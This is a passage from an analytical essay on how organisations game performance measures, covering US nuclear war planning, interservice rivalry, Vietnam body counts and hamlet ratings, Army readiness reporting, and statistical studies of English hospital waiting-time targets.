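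George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, criticised the criteria because they might lead to overkill and large force requirements, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964).

### What reviewers found

According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the first SIOP assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki. The United States had devastated Nagasaki in 1945 with one bomb of about 20 kilotons. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him, and Robert McNamara, the next defence secretary, called the levels of fallout "fantastic".

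The plan was also inflexible. In *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, an Air Force thesis, Wyrick (2016) describes how President Kennedy rejected it as unusable after a briefing in September 1961. Wyrick blames SAC's isolation from critics and competitors, and a system that punished non-compliance and rewarded loyalty. He thinks SAC's officers believed in strategic bombing, a doctrine American airmen had developed before the Second World War, and that this belief also justified their demands for more weapons and aircraft. McNamara asked for an option to attack only Soviet nuclear forces. The chiefs and an expert panel replied that this would take years, and he largely stopped pursuing it.

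Later in the 1960s, three analysts from McNamara's office visited Omaha and wrote a report that listed, as Kent remembers it, ten serious faults in the planners' methods. They recommended that a group review these methods thoroughly. The Air Force's chief of staff suspected the analysts wanted to take the plan away from Omaha, and persuaded McNamara to let Kent, by then a general, examine their report first. The chief of staff told Kent to find serious flaws in it. Harold Brown, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, told Kent there must be no whitewash.

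Kent disputed one of the analysts' criticisms, that it was "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads at a suspected missile-defence complex around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. The planners had assumed that the complex had 40 sites with 15 interceptors each, and that an interceptor had a 65 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Aiming five warheads at each site gave an 88 per cent chance of destroying it, close to the planners' criterion of 90 per cent.

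Kent asked a more sensible question, which was how many of 1,000 warheads the planners should spend on the defences so that as many as possible would reach other targets. He assumed that interceptors would work 80 per cent of the time, the top of the range in the intelligence estimates, because he thought planners should prepare for the worst case. His calculation gave these results:

| Warheads per site | Total spent on the defences | Warheads reaching other targets |
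|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 520 |
| 3 | 120 | 684 |
| 4 | 160 | 696 |
| 5 | 200 | 694 |

Two hundred warheads was clearly not a ridiculous number on these assumptions, although 160 did slightly better. But the planners had assumed 65 per cent, not 80. With their figure, Kent's method gives three warheads per site as the best choice, which would let 794 reach other targets, compared with 770 if the planners sent five to each site. The number of interceptors matters even more. If each site had five interceptors that worked 80 per cent of the time, using 200 warheads on the sites would leave 800 for other targets, while ignoring the defences would let 840 through.

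Kent accepts that the planners reached roughly the right answer "perhaps not for entirely compelling reasons". He had expected the analysts to question the number of interceptors, but they refused to discuss the figures and their report came to nothing. He advises anyone who wants to discredit a report to concentrate on the one item that is obviously wrong. This can win an argument, but here it left the other nine criticisms unanswered and protected the planners from the review that might have settled them.

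Between 1989 and 1991, Franklin Miller led a civilian review of the nuclear war plan at the Pentagon. It found extensive duplication and led to large cuts in the number of targets. This is better evidence of excess than the complaints of rival services, because Miller's team had no weapons of its own to promote. It is still hard to say how much of the excess came from the services' interests. Presidents had also asked for a threat that nobody could doubt, and secrecy kept most potential critics from seeing the details.

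There was also no agreed standard of success. Kent thought the aim was to deter a Soviet attack, and that moving a few weapons between targets would have almost no effect on deterrence. Others thought the aim was to guarantee a certain level of destruction. A second weapon aimed at a city that the first would have destroyed is wasted if the aim is deterrence, but may be necessary if the aim is guaranteed destruction. By the four-part test, the SIOP is a fairly strong case of wasted resources and a weaker case of a service knowingly putting its own interests first.

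### Programme budgets and stable shares

In 1961 McNamara introduced a budgeting system that grouped spending by purpose and projected it several years ahead. Officials could compare a bomber with a missile or a submarine that did the same job, instead of considering each service's budget separately. Friedman and colleagues describe how McNamara used this system, a larger staff and new legal powers to control military programmes as no earlier secretary had. He cancelled the B-70 bomber and the Skybolt missile, and the number of strategic bombers fell from more than 1,800 in 1959 to 549 in 1969.

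McNamara also tried to break the link between target lists and budgets. If the Air Force needed enough missiles to destroy every Soviet missile, each new Soviet missile would justify more American ones, so he forbade the services to calculate their requirements this way. He based the budget instead on "assured destruction", the damage that American forces could still inflict after a Soviet attack. This limited their requests, but someone at the centre can choose a measure to suit a decision as easily as a service can. Friedman and colleagues note that the calculation conveniently matched the forces McNamara already planned to buy.

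In the 1950s the services attacked each other's weapons in public, which gave civilians useful arguments against all of them. Under McNamara they adapted by settling their differences privately and presenting a common position. By the end of the 1960s the Army and Air Force each received about a third of the budget and the Navy slightly less than 30 per cent, and the shares stayed roughly equal for the rest of the Cold War. This stable division probably spared the services some of the effort that departments otherwise waste on trying to sway decisions in their favour. It also gave each service less reason to reveal what it knew about the others. As submarine missiles became accurate enough to destroy well-protected targets, the Navy could have argued that they made land-based missiles unnecessary, but it had little to gain from a fight with the Air Force and kept quiet.

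This resembles the collusion that can defeat Groves's payments for honest reporting. But stable shares alone don't prove collusion, since each service also had a lasting role in defending Europe. Friedman and colleagues wrote for the Cato Institute, which favours a much smaller military budget, and they wanted to abolish both bombers and land-based missiles. Their best evidence comes from the Clinton administration's nuclear review, when Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, suggested doing this and relying on as few as ten submarines. The services and their supporters in Congress opposed the idea, and it wasn't adopted.

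More recent reforms are meant to make the system faster as well as more coherent. McNamara's system had changed its name but kept its basic structure. In March 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended replacing it with one that tied budgets more closely to strategy and let officials move money more easily. In August 2025 the Pentagon began closing down the process by which a joint body reviewed the services' requirements for new weapons. The services gained more freedom to approve their own requirements, while a new board would identify the most important joint problems and direct some money to them. This should reduce delay, but it also lets a service state a need, approve it and then ask for the money to meet it.

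### Service interests in wargames

Services also use wargames to explore their future needs. Each American service runs its own large series, known as Title 10 games after the part of the law that makes it responsible for organising, training and equipping its forces. Haffa and Patton (2001), who had been players and assessors in several of these games, observed in *Wargames* that each service played with the advanced forces it hoped to have, often while assuming that the others had progressed more slowly. The Navy and Marine Corps liked scenarios in which American forces couldn't use bases on land, but the Army and Air Force, which depend on such bases, were far less interested.

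McCabe's master's thesis, *Service Parochialism and the Defense Planning Process* (2016), examined the war games more systematically, using official reports from 1979 onwards and interviews with experts. McCabe found that the services chose games that reflected their traditional interests. Five of the seven recent Navy games concerned medium- or high-intensity wars, as did four of the six most recent Marine Corps games and all three Army games from 2012 to 2014. Such wars justify aircraft carriers, submarines and advanced fighters, but smaller conflicts and relief operations are much more common. The Marines showed little interest in long land campaigns even after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

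The design of the games made it harder for players to discover that a favoured idea was wrong. In the Navy's games from the late 1970s and 1980s, two teams had tried to outwit each other. The recent Navy and Marine Corps games usually had no independent enemy team, or gave it only a minor role. Players could find problems in a plan to operate from bases at sea, for example, but they couldn't abandon it for a different strategy. The Army used active opponents more often, though it still preferred games about large wars.

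McCabe does not claim that the services deliberately rigged the games. A service may reasonably prepare for an unlikely war if losing it would be a disaster. The change in design may also have followed from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which made joint commands responsible for fighting wars and left the services to concentrate on preparing their forces. Neither the Army nor the Air Force gave McCabe any reports from the previous fifteen years. The thesis therefore leaves out the Air Force and fills some of the gaps on the Army with unclassified RAND reports. Several of the Navy's games were secret. The thesis is good evidence that the services choose games that suit their view of themselves, but it doesn't show that a biased game led to a bad purchase.

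McCabe also doubts that taking budget powers away from the services will solve the problem. McCabe argues that services want autonomy so they can remain the kind of organisation they think they are, and that threats to this autonomy can make them more protective. This explanation is closer to Kier's than to one based on money.

### The case for rivalry

Competition between services can be useful because each has a reason to find the weaknesses in the others' plans. Friedman and colleagues point out that Eisenhower professed to hate interservice rivalry, but his tight budgets encouraged it and gave him a real choice of strategies. The Navy argued for a small force at sea, and the Army argued for more conventional troops to give a president an alternative to nuclear war. The Air Force opposed sparing Soviet cities until about 1960, then took up the idea when Polaris threatened its role. All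 three were promoting themselves, but they produced better arguments about bombers, missiles and escalation than a united military would have had reason to make. Powerful interests defeated the Navy's proposal for a smaller force, but the National Security Archive considers the questions it raised worth revisiting because nobody resolved them during the Cold War.

Duplication can also provide insurance. *Targeting Organizations* (Schmidt, 1993) compares central and separate targeting staffs. Schmidt, an Air Force major who had served on the joint staff in Omaha, recommends more centralisation because it saves effort and concentrates expertise. But he acknowledges that separate units can respond faster, and that if one fails another can take over. Duplication protects best when the units would fail for different reasons. If an air defence stops one force of bombers, a second force adds little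 protection, but a submarine's missiles might still get through.

Haffa and Patton give more weight to a wargame's conclusion when several services reach it separately, using different scenarios. For instance, the Army, Navy and Air Force games all suggested that enemy missiles and air defences would make it hard to send forces into a region, and that stealthy aircraft and submarines would be valuable early in a war. Where the results differ, Haffa and Patton want each service to examine the others' findings. One service's game can support almost any programme if nobody outside that service questions the assumptions.

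Rivalry between services provides less information when a service can gain by exaggerating a threat. In the late 1950s, Air Force intelligence was especially prominent in predicting that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States. The prediction also brought the Navy more money for Polaris. By early 1961, reconnaissance satellites and Soviet defectors had shown that the Soviet Union had no such lead. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the danger, increased spending on missiles anyway.

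## Battlefield counts and readiness reports

Unlike the nuclear planners, American commanders in Vietnam could test their methods in battle, but after years of fighting they still disagreed about whether they were winning.

In a war with a front line, a map shows much of an army's progress. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, begins with Normandy in 1944, where the Allies could measure progress by troops ashore, ground held and, when the advance stalled, hedgerows taken. An inflated count of German dead would not have misled anyone for long, because commanders could check whether the front had moved. In South Vietnam, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, would return to an area after American troops had cleared it and left, so the American command, MACV, had to measure something other than ground.

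Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured almost everything in the Vietnam War, including air sorties, weapons losses, road security and control of the population. CNA, an American defence research organisation, lists body counts and the Hamlet Evaluation System as two of the three main methods the Pentagon used to assess the war.

### From the jungle to the White House

After a fight in thick jungle, a company reported how many of the enemy it had killed. Soldiers could count a body twice or guess at kills they couldn't confirm, and a high count helped the company commander. Battalion and brigade commanders passed these figures on, and many officers had only a one-year tour to show results. MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, needed evidence to show Washington that its strategy was working. The Johnson and Nixon administrations wanted favourable figures to give sceptical reporters and a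 tired public.

Senior officers also put pressure on their subordinates over the body count. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation in which a colonel told a general that the Vietcong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

Small exaggerations compound as a report passes up through the levels of command. If the true figure is 100 and four successive levels each add 10 per cent, the capital receives a figure of 146. Collecting more reports doesn't correct this, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Blanken and Lepore modelled the choice of wartime measures and conclude that superiors who give too little weight to a measure's effect on incentives will receive information with a systematic positive bias.

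### Sorties over North Vietnam

The Air Force and the Navy both bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder, from 1965 to 1968. According to a speaker at a colloquium published by the Navy Department Library, the war in Southeast Asia lacked the sole operational commander and single targeting plan of the 1991 Gulf War. Sortie totals, which count each flight by each aircraft, were an easy way to compare the two services. Critics accuse the services of competing to fly the most sorties, and of sending out part-loaded aircraft during a munitions shortage in 1966 to keep the numbers up.

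Units judged by their sortie counts might have sent aircraft out half-loaded to raise the number. Suppose a base has 300 tons of bombs and each aircraft can carry three tons. It can fly 100 full sorties or 200 half-loaded ones. Flying half-loaded doubles the sortie count and drops the same tonnage, but it sends twice as many crews over the enemy's guns.

The accusation is still hard to prove. A light load can be sensible if the target is small or distant, so a part-loaded aircraft isn't proof that anyone was chasing a total. The USAF Historical Division Liaison Office included a section on matching munitions to combat sortie needs in its study of Air Force planning for 1966, which is equally consistent with a real supply problem and with a race. To distinguish the two, a historian would need the orders and targets for individual flights, and evidence that commanders would have flown fewer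 if nobody had compared the totals.

Even an accurate sortie count can also omit losses. Fey (2016), in *The Effects of Leadership on Carrier Air Wing Sixteen's Loss Rates*, studied the unit with the highest loss rates in naval aviation during the Vietnam War. In 122 days of combat from June 1967 to January 1968, the carrier *Oriskany* lost half its aircraft and a third of its pilots. Those losses don't show that the Navy was competing for sorties, but a sensible measure would have accounted for them. Commanders could have estimated the damage done per aircraft lost, although even that would not have shown whether the bombing was changing North Vietnam's policy.

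### The body count

In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, McNamara and the secretary of state gave General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, several goals for the year, including inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland's intelligence chief later said this meant that "enemy bodies had to be counted".

The goal made moderate errors dangerous. Suppose the enemy can replace 6,000 men a month and American units report killing 7,000. If the reports overstate the true number by 30 per cent, the real figure is about 5,400, so the enemy force is growing while the reports show it shrinking.

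Daddis uses Operation Attleboro, in autumn 1966, to show what even an accurate body count would have left out. American units reported 1,016 casualties in a Vietcong division northwest of Saigon. Airmen had dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, or nearly 12 tons for each reported casualty. General William DePuy, who commanded the later fighting, was extremely satisfied. But after the first week of November the Vietcong refused to fight and withdrew towards Cambodia. They returned once his combat units had left, and their political hold on the villages had survived. Because the Vietcong could largely decide when to fight, they could also largely determine how many bodies there were to count.

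Selective effort probably did more harm here than false reporting. Commanders looking for large enemy units paid less attention to the insurgents' political organisation in the villages, because targeting it added little to the body count. MACV also tended to play down damage that would have made its operations look less successful. In Operation Masher/White Wing, in early 1966, it discounted the hamlets its forces had destroyed, the civilians they had killed and the refugees they had created.

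Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* offers some statistical evidence that this way of fighting hurt the American cause. It compares places on either side of a boundary between military regions that followed different strategies. The strategy that relied on overwhelming firepower plausibly increased insurgent attacks and worsened attitudes towards the United States. The regions differed in their whole approach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the body count, but it supports the idea that killing more of the enemy could leave the South less secure.

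Daddis thinks the body count made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the thinly populated Central Highlands, but much less sense in a Mekong Delta village. General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, thought the security of the population was a better standard, but he never revised MACV's measures to match.

### What the generals said afterwards

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served in Vietnam, surveyed his fellow generals in September 1974. He sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) gives the response rate as 64 per cent, while the bookseller World of Books gives it as 67 per cent. Kinnard also interviewed 20 of the respondents.

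Kinnard later told *The Washington Post* that 61 per cent of the generals he surveyed had called the body count "grossly exaggerated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* says nearly two-thirds called it "often inflated", which is milder, since units could often inflate a count by 5 per cent without doing much harm. In their comments, one general called the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour, and another wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

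The result can't be due only to which generals chose to reply. If 64 per cent replied and 61 per cent of those thought the counts inflated, that is about 39 per cent of all 173 generals, even if everyone who didn't reply thought the counts were accurate. But the generals were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and few of them had counted bodies themselves. The survey is therefore strong evidence that senior officers distrusted the figures, but only weak evidence of how wrong the figures were.

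Two other results suggest that accuracy wasn't the only problem. According to Daddis, 55 per cent of the generals called the kill ratio, which compares enemy and friendly deaths, a misleading way to estimate progress, and it could mislead even if reported honestly. The generals also disagreed about "search and destroy", the practice of hunting enemy units, which produced most of the counts. HistoryNet reports that 38 per cent thought it sound, 26 per cent thought it sound only at first, and 32 per cent thought it unsound.

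Some commanders ignored the body count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said he didn't know his division's count and didn't much care.

### Rating the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which MACV began using in January 1967, was a serious attempt at a better measure of pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Every month, the American adviser in each district rated every hamlet on military, political, economic and social conditions. Advisory staff in the province reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

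The advisers had a reason to exaggerate, since the ratings could be seen as a judgement of their own work. The Army hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the ratings. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) visited 40 district teams in 18 provinces for *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*. Saigon university students interviewed villagers and hamlet chiefs, and the researchers compared the advisers' ratings with those of the villagers, the chiefs and the research team's own analysts.

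A study of advisers' ratings in Vietnam found no evidence that advisers inflated them, or that ratings drifted upwards during an adviser's tour. Security ratings were reasonably reliable, while those for economic and social development were more doubtful. Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable ratings overall, as did those in districts with a civilian adviser. This is good evidence against the assumption that anyone with a stake in a number will distort it, but it isn't conclusive. The study covered the rating system's first year, and its fieldwork began in August 1967, before the Tet offensive made bad news much more embarrassing.

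Pool and colleagues claimed reliability but not validity. They could show that different observers agreed about a hamlet, but they had no independent standard of pacification to check the observers against. If villagers hid their sympathies from both the students and the adviser, the observers could all agree and still be wrong.

They also noticed a source of honest error. An adviser who got to know a hamlet better might change its rating even though nothing had happened there, and officials in Saigon would read this as progress or decline. They suggested that advisers mark such changes with an asterisk. They recommended that superiors judge advisers on candour and accuracy, not on progress, and that provinces stop asking advisers to justify changes.

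The ratings affected more than the adviser's career, because the Air Force used them in planning. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary of their research that a later version of the system combined answers to 169 questions into one security score from 1 to 5. The computer rounded the score to the nearest whole number and did not save the original. A hamlet at 3.49 therefore became a 3 and one at 3.51 became a 4, and planners could not see how similar they were. Security was only one factor in allocating the weekly bombing missions, but a lower score made bombing more likely.

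The rounding created something close to an experiment, since hamlets just below and just above a threshold had been similar before the bombing. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced non-communist civic life. An honest low rating could thus lead to bombing that made the hamlet less secure, which would justify another low rating. The ratings could therefore work against the goal they were meant to serve even if nobody gamed them. Printing unrounded scores would have helped a little, but the planners mainly needed to check how bombing affected the hamlets.

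### Many measures and no agreed strategy

Daddis found from its records that Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) knew early on that counting the dead was inadequate and collected indicators on nearly every part of the war. He therefore considers it too simple to treat the body count as the Army's measure of success, as most histories of the war do. He concludes that the command "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing", because its staff spent far more effort gathering figures than analysing them and rarely connected them to strategic objectives.

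Daddis gives two main reasons. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and the Army never settled whether its main enemy was the North Vietnamese army or the insurgents in the South. Crane (2012), reviewing *No Sure Victory*, the book Daddis based on this research, describes a system that "mistook effort for progress". With so many figures to choose from, people could support almost any conclusion. History News Network quotes *Time* magazine's complaint in early 1970 that every assessment of the war contradicted itself.

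Kinnard's generals and Daddis describe different failures, and the one Daddis describes seems more fundamental. If every company had counted honestly, MACV would have known more precisely how many people it had killed, but still not what the killing had achieved. Vietnam is also an awkward case of goal displacement because the people involved could not state the goal clearly enough for anyone to tell when a measure had replaced it. The exception came in 1972, when North Vietnam attacked with tanks and regular troops. An American adviser besieged in An Loc recalled that success became simple to judge again, because it depended on whether a unit was holding its ground.

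### More training than the year allows

In peacetime an army has no battles to count, so it reports its readiness to fight. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) starts from a 2002 Army War College calculation that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. If none of the training could overlap, a commander who did nothing else could complete at most 86 per cent of it.

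In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined 16 locations where companies were preparing for deployment, and found none where the companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks. This is better evidence of the overload than a calculation from a calendar, but it doesn't show what the companies reported.

Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Officers usually began by denying they had ever filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain described how a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that every soldier had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready,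 though he knew they would break down if anyone ordered them to move.

Some of this was false reporting and some was selective effort. One officer said that if the Army gave him 20 tasks in a day when he could do only two or three, he would do 15 badly and hope nobody noticed the other five. In other cases the timetable made accuracy impossible. A brigade's weekly report was due on Friday, so battalions reported on Thursday and companies on Wednesday, and the companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet.

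The officers had often convinced themselves they were protecting their soldiers. During a handover between units on deployment, a bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement, and both needed assessment for brain injury. Their captain falsified one officer's distance from the explosion because he feared evacuation would leave the platoon without a leader. He may have been right about the platoon, but the assessment rule existed partly because commanders in his position have a strong reason to keep an injured officer in place.

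Pentagon staff who received the reports said they knew the reports were unreliable, and one admitted to having sent in inaccurate data himself in an earlier job. The falsehoods were still harmful because the staff couldn't tell which figures to discount. Each officer also decided privately what was trivial enough to lie about. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered the omission a serious breach of duty.

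Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or say how many officers admitted to what, so their study can't be used to estimate how often false certification happened. The admissions that came after 20 minutes may reflect growing candour or persistent questioning. The study does show that officers of different ranks in several places were familiar with false certification, which is worrying in itself.

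They recommend imposing fewer requirements, accepting a report of 85 per cent, and using sampling or audits instead of an officer's signature on minor matters. Sampling would work well for vehicles. Suppose an inspector picks ten at random and has them driven. If 90 per cent of all the vehicles are ready, five or more of the ten would fail in only about one in 600 inspections, so one such result would be strong evidence that the report was false.

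### Ratings that improve before the commander leaves

In March 2009 President Obama promised "clear metrics" for the war in Afghanistan. The Washington Times (2009) suggested that some were obvious, such as the number of enemy attacks. But a senior officer told Wong and Gerras that troops sometimes did not report contact with the enemy, because each report required a PowerPoint "storyboard" that they thought useless. A captain said he had started copying and pasting old storyboards. Inflated counts had exaggerated American success in Vietnam, and missing reports could have the same effect, because attacks would appear to fall if enough of them went unreported.

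American commanders also rated the readiness of the partner forces they advised. These ratings often followed the Americans' deployment schedules. A colonel said that they fell to red when he arrived and rose from yellow to green when he was ready to leave. A commander who rates the partner harshly on arrival gets credit when the ratings rise, and his successor can do the same. The partner force could go through several of these cycles without improving.

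Pool and colleagues had looked for this same drift among the hamlet advisers and had not found it. The comparison is imperfect because Pool and colleagues tested actual ratings, while Wong and Gerras collected recollections. Honest error could also explain part of the pattern. A new commander may notice every fault in an unfamiliar force, then come to appreciate what it can do after months of working with it.

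The outgoing and incoming commanders could easily have produced a better measure by rating the same force separately in the same week. The force could hardly have changed in that time, so any consistent gap between their ratings would have come from the commanders. But this check could not make a single rating fit a whole country. As OUPblog points out, conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan varied by province, as they had in Vietnam, and central appraisals were likely to miss the local conditions that drove the fighting.

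## Statistical studies of targets in public services and firms

Thousands of records may show a pattern that honest error would not produce, whereas one officer's rating can drift for innocent reasons. Researchers can therefore look for gaming without needing anyone to admit to it. They can sometimes also estimate whether a target helped the people it was meant to help, which is seldom possible with the records of factories and armies.

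### Traces of gaming in records

The most visible sign that people are responding to a target is bunching, an unusual number of results that just meet a threshold. Suppose an ambulance service has to reach urgent calls within eight minutes. Without the deadline, we would expect about 60 calls to take between six and seven minutes, 50 between seven and eight, and 40 between eight and nine. If the log shows 75 and 15 for the last two groups, about 25 calls seem to have moved from late to on time. Researchers estimate this number by fitting a smooth curve to the times well away from the deadline and measuring how far the recorded times near the deadline depart from that curve. The spike shows that somebody responded to the deadline, but not whether crews drove faster or a clerk changed the log.

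Another method compares the targeted figure with one the sub-unit doesn't control. In 2004–05, according to Bevan and Hood, English hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients said so in a survey. Misreporting may not explain the whole gap, since patients can misremember or start timing their visit before the receptionist does. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

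Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, turn Goodhart's law into a statistical test. They estimate how closely a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding the measure, and treat a weaker correlation as a sign of gaming. They find this weakening in data from a public organisation. A correlation can also weaken for other reasons, such as when every unit moves close to the target and the measure varies little between them.

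To estimate what would have happened without the target, which none of these methods shows, researchers look for a similar place that had none. If waits fall by 30 days in a country with a target and by 10 in a country without one, the estimated effect of the target is a 20-day reduction. This assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Ambulance times

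From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) gave each of its organisations, known as trusts, an annual star rating that depended heavily on a few targets. A poor rating embarrassed the trust publicly, and its managers could lose their jobs. One target, dating from 1996, was for ambulance trusts to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03, the first year the target counted towards the stars, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent.

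Bevan and Hood cite an inspectorate's finding that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Trusts also classified their own calls, and the share they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns. This might have been a real improvement for townspeople, who would have got ambulances sooner, but rural patients would have waited longer. Nobody measured the effect on patients' survival, so the evidence shows that trusts manipulated their figures but not that patients as a whole were worse off.

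The definition of a response created another problem. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment therefore had a further wait that the target didn't count. LSE's account of Bevan's research lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, which seems too generous given what the inspectors found.

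### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Bevan and Hood describe several ways of gaming this target. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. To meet a related target of providing a bed within 12 hours for patients awaiting admission, staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

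*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for harmful side effects of targets across all 155 hospital trusts in England. It found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. This is an important corrective to anecdotes, which can make a rare abuse look normal. But a study of whole trusts can easily miss a practice that harms a few patients in a few places, such as making ambulances queue on a bad night.

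Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied records of 24.7 million individual visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals faced fines for missing the four-hour target. The number of visits ending just before four hours spiked sharply. The researchers had no reliable data from before the target and no comparison group, so they used this bunching to estimate what waits would have been without the target.

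The harder part was separating the target's effect on treatment from its effect on which patients leave when. Suppose hospitals normally admit 30 per cent of patients who leave shortly before four hours and 50 per cent of those who leave later. If the target speeds up enough of the later patients that they make up half of those leaving just before the deadline, the admission rate there will rise to 40 per cent without any change in doctors' decisions. If the actual rate is 45 per cent, the remaining 5 percentage points are the target's effect on decisions.

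Gruber and colleagues estimated that the NHS's four-hour waiting time target cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, many of whom received little treatment on the ward. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) estimates that admissions rose by about 12 per cent and costs by £95 per affected patient. Hospitals therefore gamed the target by admitting some patients to stop the clock on their waits. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients, and deaths within a year by 3 per cent. The second percentage is smaller mainly because more patients die over a year anyway. IFS estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of treatments the NHS routinely funds.

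False records don't seem to explain the result. If clerks had invented times, certain final digits would probably appear too often, and a check for this pattern suggested that less than 1 per cent of records were wrong. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and risked fines, which they could have avoided by falsifying a few more records.

The estimate depends on two assumptions that are harder to check. The first is that the target didn't affect patients far from the deadline, although a doctor who hurries to finish with one patient might neglect another who has just arrived. The second is that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would have waited longer. If staff had picked the less sick ones, the death rate just before four hours would have looked lower even if no lives had been saved. Patients' age and other recorded characteristics gave little sign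 of such selection, but staff can see things that aren't in the database. The evidence that speed, and not admission, saved lives is also weaker than the evidence for the fall in deaths, and an article on VoxEU acknowledges that it is not causal.

This is still the best reason not to treat a spike as proof of goal displacement. The deadline distorted medical decisions and wasted some money, but patients were apparently better off than they would have been without the incentive. A better target might have saved the same lives without the unnecessary admissions. The estimate comes from years when most hospitals were meeting the target, whereas by December 2019 hospitals dealt with only 79.8 per cent of patients in time.

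### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

In 2000 the English government limited waits for non-emergency hospital treatment to 18 months from March 2001, then lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a 12-month limit for most of this period, but didn't publish each hospital's waits or threaten managers in the same way. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the two countries from 1997 to 2004, leaving out the year in which Scotland gained control of its own health policy.

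The average wait fell by 13 days in England relative to Scotland, and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than the comparison predicted, with no detectable fall in emergency admissions. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland.

These gains are impressive but depend heavily on what happened in Scotland. The coefficients imply that the longest waits, measured in the same way, fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. More than half of the estimated effect is therefore a rise that England is assumed to have avoided. Propper and colleagues point out that waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar trend to Scotland's, which makes the comparison more convincing. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital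 Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the size of the effect varied between published and unpublished data, although England improved relative to Scotland on both.

To check that the targets were responsible, Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When this share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent. But hospitals also suspended about 2 per cent more patients, which stopped the count of their waiting time, and removed nearly 3 per cent more from the list. Some of these patients had moved away, died or become too ill for an operation, but there is no obvious reason for such events to become more common as a deadline approaches.

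Propper and colleagues found no link between this pressure and mortality. They concluded that the suspensions and removals probably either reflected better list management or were too few to affect overall results. They also recognised that their measures covered only treated patients, which weakens this argument. Someone whom a hospital removed from the list and never admitted could have suffered without affecting the statistics.

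Death rates also exclude serious harm that isn't fatal. According to Bevan and Hood, managers at one major hospital met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. The theory of several tasks predicts this distortion, and unlike most reports of gaming, this one includes a count of the people harmed. But it covers only one hospital, so it can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurred.

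Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015), in *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care*, estimated the whole distribution of waits separately for each English hospital and found bunching before the limit in almost all of them. Some hospitals treated everyone faster, but about 60 per cent shortened the longest waits by lengthening the waits of patients who would previously have been treated quickly. These results challenge the more reassuring findings of Propper and colleagues, who saw no bunching just below the limit and no clear change in the order of treatment.

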